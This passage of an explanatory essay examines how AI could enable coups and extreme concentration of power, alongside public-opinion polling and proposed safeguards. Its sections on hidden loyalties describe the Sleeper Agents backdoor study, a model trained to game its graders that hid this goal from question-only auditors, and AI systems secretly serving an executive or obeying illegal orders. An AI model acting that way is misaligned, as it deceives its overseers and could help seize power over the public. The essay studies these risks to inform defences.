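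If capture means that companies write their own rules, the accord, which Sacks praised, is a better example than anything Amodei has proposed. Sacks could fairly reply that a voluntary agreement cannot keep competitors out of the market. The danger of such an agreement is that its rules will be too weak. Since July 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own industry body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would among other things define how companies report incidents. Görgen objects that OpenAI left the Australian break-in off a list of incidents it published in September. An industry body can know far more about the technology than a ministry does, but its members would decide how much the public hears about their own misconduct.

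### What the public wants

Americans are more worried about AI than their government's policies suggest. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. Because answers can depend on a question's wording, Our World in Data compared five surveys that asked about AI in different ways. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) reports that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. It also cites a September poll by Quinnipiac University in which 73% were "somewhat" or "very" concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That combined figure may overstate people's alarm, since "somewhat concerned" can mean very little.

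Americans have little trust in AI companies and no more in the government to regulate AI. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It found that 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Of the 1,013 AI experts Pew also surveyed, 55% had little or no confidence in the companies.

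The public wants slower AI development and the president prefers light rules, as the oligarchy argument would predict. Another, simpler explanation is that few people chose a candidate for Congress because of AI, and politicians can safely ignore a majority that votes on other issues. A ballot measure on a data centre avoids this problem because people vote on that issue alone.

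## How a small group could use AI to take over a state

A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group, usually by force or the threat of force. The plotters have always needed many people to cooperate. Some soldiers have to occupy the capital, others have to stay in their barracks, and officials have to carry out the new rulers' orders. In an AI-enabled coup, AI would do the work of these helpers, so the plotters would not have to win them over.

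### Why plotters and dictators have needed helpers

Military officers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. A few battalions have sometimes been enough when the rest of the army did not intervene. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that most officers want to be on the winning side, so plotters try to convince everyone that they have already won. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there support democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

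On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of them moved slowly, and the special forces commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers out of the building. Enough lawmakers got in to vote against martial law within three hours, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it credited the vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

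Officials can refuse too. In January 2021 Donald Trump asked Georgia's chief election official, Brad Raffensperger, to "find" enough votes to reverse Trump's defeat in the state, and Raffensperger declined. But one person's refusal may not stop an order from being carried out. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government imprisoned him and sent in troops under other commanders, and those troops killed at least several hundred people.

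Dictators also need helpers to stay in power. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and well over 150,000 informants to watch a country of 16 million. AI could do much of the listening and reading that these people did.

A plot is more likely to stay secret if it needs fewer helpers. Suppose that it needs 100 people and that each has a 1% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 500 people it is less than 1%, but with five it is 95%. Real soldiers and officials watch what others do, so their decisions are not independent. Copies of one AI model would be even less independent, since a thousand of them would probably all make the same choice. If the model was willing to help, the plotters would face no more resistance from a thousand copies than from one, though they would have no AI helpers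 if it reliably refused.

### Three ways AI could replace the helpers

Forethought's report describes three developments that would make a coup easier if AI became better than the best human experts at developing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and could control robots as capable as soldiers. No army has yet replaced its soldiers with such robots.

The most straightforward route is an AI workforce that openly obeys one leader. A president who commands the armed forces has a legitimate reason to want military AI to follow presidential orders, but those orders may conflict with the law. In one of Forethought's hypothetical scenarios, an army threatened by a rival hurries to buy robot soldiers. The manufacturers have trained the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so the robots follow illegal orders in some situations.

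Armies are usually careful about who can command what, so such a mistake is less likely in peacetime. But the danger extends beyond robots. Governments have many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack staff. With enough AI inspectors, a leader could have every critic's tax returns examined and leave supporters alone. Human officials might object or tell a journalist. A leader who had taken power with human help could also replace those allies with AI afterwards, which no dictator has been able to do.

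AI might instead have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve its users while secretly working for someone else, most likely an executive of the company that made it. If the company used that AI to train its next models, the AI could pass the loyalty on to them, and some of those models might end up in the government or the army. Forethought judged in 2025 that hiding a loyalty in a prominent model would still take so much technical work that somebody would notice. Fewer people would be able to notice if AI did the work.

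Researchers have shown in a limited way that models can hide what they will do. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe computer code when told the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But the researchers had deliberately trained it in, with a very simple trigger. A hidden loyalty that guided a model sensibly through years of unforeseen events would be much more complicated than this.

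The third development is exclusive access to the most capable AI. Companies use their models internally for months before selling them, and might never sell those that are best at hacking or designing weapons. Many employees can use the strongest models today because they need them for research. If AI did the research instead, a few executives could keep that access for themselves, and might demand to use the models without monitoring. Senior officials could do the same, citing national security.

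When Forethought published its report in April 2025, no American law required companies to disclose what their internal models could do. California's 2025 safety law now requires the largest developers to summarize for the state any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. This gives officials some warning, though they depend on the companies' own assessments.

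The three developments would reinforce one another. In Forethought's longest scenario, the US government puts all advanced AI development under one official, the fictional Nathan Reeves, in 2030. He replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him, then has it make every later system secretly loyal to him. The armed forces adopt those systems. When the president moves towards war, Reeves uses the systems to take over the government. The takeover succeeds only because nobody outside the project has AI good enough to inspect them.

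### Elections that continue but stop mattering

Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, also describes a slower route that requires no coup. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, she imagines a United States that AI has made very rich. Elections continue, and the candidate who promises voters the most material benefits wins. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people hear and believe. Most voters do not object, because they are getting richer. Qureshi, the interviewer, summarises Hadshar's view as a warning that such gradual changes deserve attention alongside deliberate seizures of power.

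Elections might lose influence if technology advances too quickly. At ten times today's pace, a four-year term would contain 40 years' worth of change, and voters would be judging decisions that nobody could reverse. People might also rely on AI advisers to understand events. 80,000 Hours warns that these advisers could favour the companies that made them, either because the companies wanted this or because nobody had checked for it during training. Fisher's experiment with politically biased chatbots makes some influence of this kind plausible.

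This route is hard to test because its early stages look like ordinary lobbying. One sign would be governments no longer doing anything popular that the leading AI companies opposed. The United States had not reached that point in 2026, when voters blocked data centres in many towns. AI can also help citizens. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) calls AI a crucial tool of repression but argues that it also helps activists organise and makes corruption much harder for autocrats to hide. That benefit depends on citizens having good AI of their own, and a government or company with exclusive access to the best systems could outmatch it.

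### Whether a company could overpower its own government

In *Could a company overpower nations?* (June 2026), the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra points out that people already use AI to defend themselves against AI. AI can find so many software weaknesses that developers need AI to repair them in time. She expects the same to happen with fraud, propaganda and eventually drones, until every army depends on AI for protection from other armies' AI.

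This is manageable while several companies have similar models, because a government can use one company's AI to check another's. But Cotra warns that if AI research accelerates sharply, the few months that separate Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could become an enormous gap in ability. People might then have to rely "entirely on *Claude*" for protection from Claude.

The leading company could use this position in two ways. It could sell its AI to the government, so that the police and armed forces depended on systems that ultimately obeyed the company. Or it could keep its best AI to itself and use it to quickly develop weapons that threatened even the American armed forces. Selling looks easier, since the company would not have to build a rival army. The second option has the same weakness as Aschenbrenner's theory of a decisive lead, because a company that has designed a weapon still has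 to manufacture it.

Cotra's argument depends on very fast progress, as she acknowledges, because the government could otherwise step in first. It has an army and police, and it can cut off a data centre's electricity or arrest a chief executive. A company would also need many people to ignore what it was doing while it bought chips and built factories. To succeed, it would have to become too powerful to stop before officials realised what was happening, or make them so dependent on it that they no longer dared to act.

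Nationalisation, in which the state takes over a company, is the most drastic form of intervention. Linch, a reader of Cotra's essay, considers it much more likely than a company taking over the state, and includes partial versions in which the president's officials control which models a company releases and whose wishes those models follow. American law makes sudden nationalisation difficult. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do so. But Congress could give a president that authority, and a company that depended on government contracts might cooperate without being forced.

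Forethought's *AGI and World Government* tentatively prefers a government-led project to a private one if the first AGI might come to rule the world. Company boards were not designed to govern political power, and a private company's AI might obey only its chief executive. *AI-Enabled Coups*, from the same organisation, gives more weight to the danger of government control and advises governments not to centralise AI development unless reducing other risks requires it. Nationalisation would prevent a chief executive from using a company's AI against the state, but it would give that AI to officials who already control the army.

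### Who is most likely to take control

In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (November 2026), the pseudonymous writer nonplus estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what its controllers intend. If there were a 50% chance of both conditions being met, the risk from this scenario would be about 11.5%. If superintelligence arrived but obeyed no one, the danger would instead be the loss of human control.

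The 23% is one person's judgement. It combines gut feelings about the overall risk with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings, and nonplus gives wide ranges. It refers to control over humanity's future, which is much more than control over one state, so many successful coups would not count towards it. The comparison between routes is probably more useful than the total.

Heads of government play a part in more than half of the estimated risk. Two routes contribute the most. In one, an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI. In the other, a democracy's elected leader teams up with a leading AI company. Routes in which only a company's leader takes control add up to about 8%, because the leader's government can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

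A head of government starts with advantages that a chief executive would have to acquire. Soldiers and police already take orders from the government, officials can demand secret information, and many steps towards a takeover look like ordinary use of legal powers. Unlike a company, a head of government also faces no stronger authority at home that can intervene. An autocrat has even less to overcome, since he or she may already control the courts, parliament and the press. For such a ruler, AI would mainly remove the need for loyal generals and secret police.

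If nonplus is roughly right, company leaders acting alone account for about a third of the estimated risk (8 ÷ 23), so popular accounts are wrong to treat billionaires as the main danger. Billionaires still matter, because they could also partner with a president, supplying the AI while the president supplied legal authority and an army. A president would need only one willing partner. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions in February 2026, OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours. That dispute was not an attempted coup, but it suggests that one company's refusal offers little protection if others are ready to take its place.

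### What 272 experts thought

A much larger group assessed a broader version of the risk in late 2025. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Alexander Saeri, Jess Graham and colleagues questioned 272 AI experts from around the world about 24 risks. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings with reasons, read one another's answers and can then change their own. Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew well, but could choose from all 24 when naming the three that worried them most.

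"Power centralization" came second on that list, with 23.5% of the experts placing it among their top three concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, at 26.8%. If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. The 23.5% is a share of experts, so its closeness to nonplus's 23% is a coincidence.

The experts gave power centralisation an average 18% chance (margin of error about 12 to 25%) of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as before. The estimate fell to 11% if governments and companies made practical, affordable efforts to reduce the risks. Such efforts helped more against reckless competition between developers, lowering that estimate from 17% to 7%. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because those who develop AI are often best placed to profit from it.

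The study's definition covers any concentration of power and resources that makes society more unequal, so these figures do not mean that experts see an 18% chance of a coup. The study's examples of a catastrophe include a worldwide collapse of democracy, but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion. Alphabet's shareholders lost five times that amount in a single day in October 2026. The study is good evidence that many specialists take concentrated power seriously, but it provides little evidence about the particular routes in nonplus's estimate.

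### Rivals with similar AI

Competition is perhaps the best reason to think that no small group will succeed. If a dozen organisations have AI of roughly equal ability and one uses its AI to plan a takeover, the others can use theirs to detect and resist it. The small gap between the leading companies in 2026 supports this objection, which 80,000 Hours also takes seriously.

But rivals can help only if they know about a plot and can stop it. A competitor's excellent model would not help a parliament surrounded by robots that obeyed the president. Forethought therefore thinks the danger would be higher with one dominant project but would remain serious with several. Competition offers less protection against a head of government who can give orders to all the companies at once than against a company that tries to overpower everyone else, which nonplus already considers the less likely kind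 of takeover.

Plotters might also be afraid to rely on AI. They would have to trust it completely, because most people would oppose the plot and so could not help supervise the AI. If the AI had goals of its own, it might keep the power for itself. That could deter a cautious person, but people who attempt coups accept great risks, and a leader who had used the same AI for years without trouble might feel safe.

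### Fear of a coup as a reason to seize power

Warnings about a takeover could make one more likely. If everyone believes that everyone else is trying to gain control, each has a reason to move first, which 80,000 Hours fears could start a scramble for power. Musk, Altman and the other founders of OpenAI reasoned similarly when each worried about what the others would do with AGI.

Governments have used the fear of a coup to remove limits on their own power. After part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in July 2016, his government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, and a referendum the following year gave the presidency much greater powers. Most of those dismissed had no proven part in the coup attempt. Yoon, too, said he was protecting South Korea from "anti-state forces".

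In *AI-enabled coups*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong of the Forethought report, one reader describes how a president might use AI to take over, by putting political allies in charge of the AI companies and claiming that this prevents a coup. Another replies that very few people can win such a contest and that allies often fall out, so nearly everyone would do better to cooperate in making a takeover impossible. This is sensible advice for anyone who expects to lose, which may not include a president who already controls the army.

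Oversight of companies therefore has to avoid giving the overseers more power. The rules should be ones a president would accept under a successor from the other party. Letting a committee from several parties see a company's records would pass this test more easily than letting one minister dismiss its managers.

### Training models to obey the law

Several proposals aim to make AI refuse illegal orders, as the best soldiers and officials have done. Cotra would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and to have internal controls that stop a chief executive from secretly training them otherwise. An outside body would check that the companies complied. Forethought would add rules covering acts that may not be illegal, such as giving a model a hidden loyalty. It also suggests that AI weapons should perhaps never fire on a country's own citizens at home,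 and that no one person should command enough of these weapons to stage a coup.

South Korea shows how hard the legal judgement can be. Its constitution allows a president to declare martial law in an emergency, and the Constitutional Court took four months to decide that Yoon had broken the rules. AI soldiers would have had to decide on the night he declared it. They could have followed a cautious rule, such as never preventing a parliament from meeting, without settling the whole legal question. But generals might not buy weapons that could refuse their orders, and plotters could look for actions the rules didn't cover.

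AI that obeys the law also protects people only as well as the law does. A dictator can change the law, and a democracy's laws may permit surveillance that most citizens would find alarming. This is partly why Anthropic wanted limits beyond those in the law in its dispute with the Pentagon. Law-abiding AI would help most against a sudden, plainly illegal coup, and least against a leader who slowly removed the limits on presidential power by legal means.

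### Looking for hidden loyalties

Training a model to obey the law does not help if someone has secretly trained it to pretend to obey. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could uncover a model's hidden goal. They trained a model to seek high scores from the systems that graded its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the goal. The fourth could only ask the model questions, as a customer would, and did not find it.

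The result is encouraging for audits, but it also means auditors need much more access than companies usually give outsiders. The model in the experiment was far less capable than a superintelligence would be. If one company were far ahead, its models might hide things that outside auditors' tools could not detect, and its own AI would be an unreliable auditor of itself.

Reporting audit results to a company's own board, as under the White House accord, could work if an engineer had tampered with a model, but it would be a poor safeguard against a chief executive who controls the board.

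### Sharing access and using several suppliers

Wider access would make it harder for a few people to have capabilities that nobody else could match. Cotra would require companies to sell any model they use internally. Hadshar wants several branches of government to have the best AI, so that a parliament or court would not depend on the president's systems for advice. A parliament with its own AI could, for example, check within hours whether an emergency decree gave the president unconstitutional powers.

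The more people can use a dangerous model, the more likely one of them will misuse it, so Forethought would give different groups access to different abilities. Most people could have AI that gives strategic advice. AI that is very good at hacking would go first to those who protect important computer systems, and several public bodies would supervise AI that designs weapons. Cotra's simpler rule would be easier to check but could put hacking tools on the market. Neither proposal would make everyone equal, because a company with far more chips could still run far more copies of the same model.

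A government can also buy its military AI from several suppliers. Suppose each supplier provides an equal share of the army's AI and has an independent 5% chance of having a hidden loyalty in its systems.

| Suppliers | Share of the army each provides | Chance that at least one has a hidden loyalty | Chance that all do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 50% | 10% | 0.25% |
| 4 | 25% | 19% | 0.0006% |

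Splitting the supply of an army's systems among four companies makes a hidden loyalty somewhere more likely, but makes one that affects the whole army far less likely. This is worthwhile if the loyal three-quarters of the army would stop the other quarter, but it may not be if a few battalions can take the capital before anyone reacts. The suppliers also have to be independent, because a single hidden loyalty could spread to all four if they used one company's AI to design their systems.

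A determined leader could try to abolish any of these checks. Forethought argues that some, such as the terms of a contract between a company and the government, can't be changed unless both sides agree, and that other powerful people would fight to keep the checks that protect them. It also expects that many potential plotters would act only if taking power looked easy. Nobody can test that claim in advance, but it is a good reason to put the checks in place before AI is capable enough to help with a coup.

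### Level companies or time for safety

Keeping several companies at the same level would prevent any one from overpowering the rest, but each would have less time to make its AI safe. Cotra acknowledges this conflict. It also follows from the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which a larger lead makes the leader more careful. A lead large enough to allow caution could therefore also allow a takeover.

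Whether a takeover by people or by AI is the greater danger depends partly on how bad each would be. In the LessWrong discussion, readers consider whether a takeover by people might be only a tenth as bad as one by AI. If so, a policy that lowered the risk of a human takeover by 5 percentage points would be worthwhile only if it raised the risk of an AI takeover by less than half a point. If the two were equally bad, the limit would be 5 points. Keeping AI companies level with one another might raise the risk of an AI takeover by more than half a point if it made all of them hurry.

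Other measures reduce both risks. An audit for loyalty to the chief executive may also find goals nobody intended, and security that keeps a plotter from tampering with a model also makes it harder for the model to escape. Cotra's proposals are meant to let one company stay ahead without letting it use its lead against everyone else. Amodei's proposed waiting period would slow all leading companies equally, but only in countries that adopted it.
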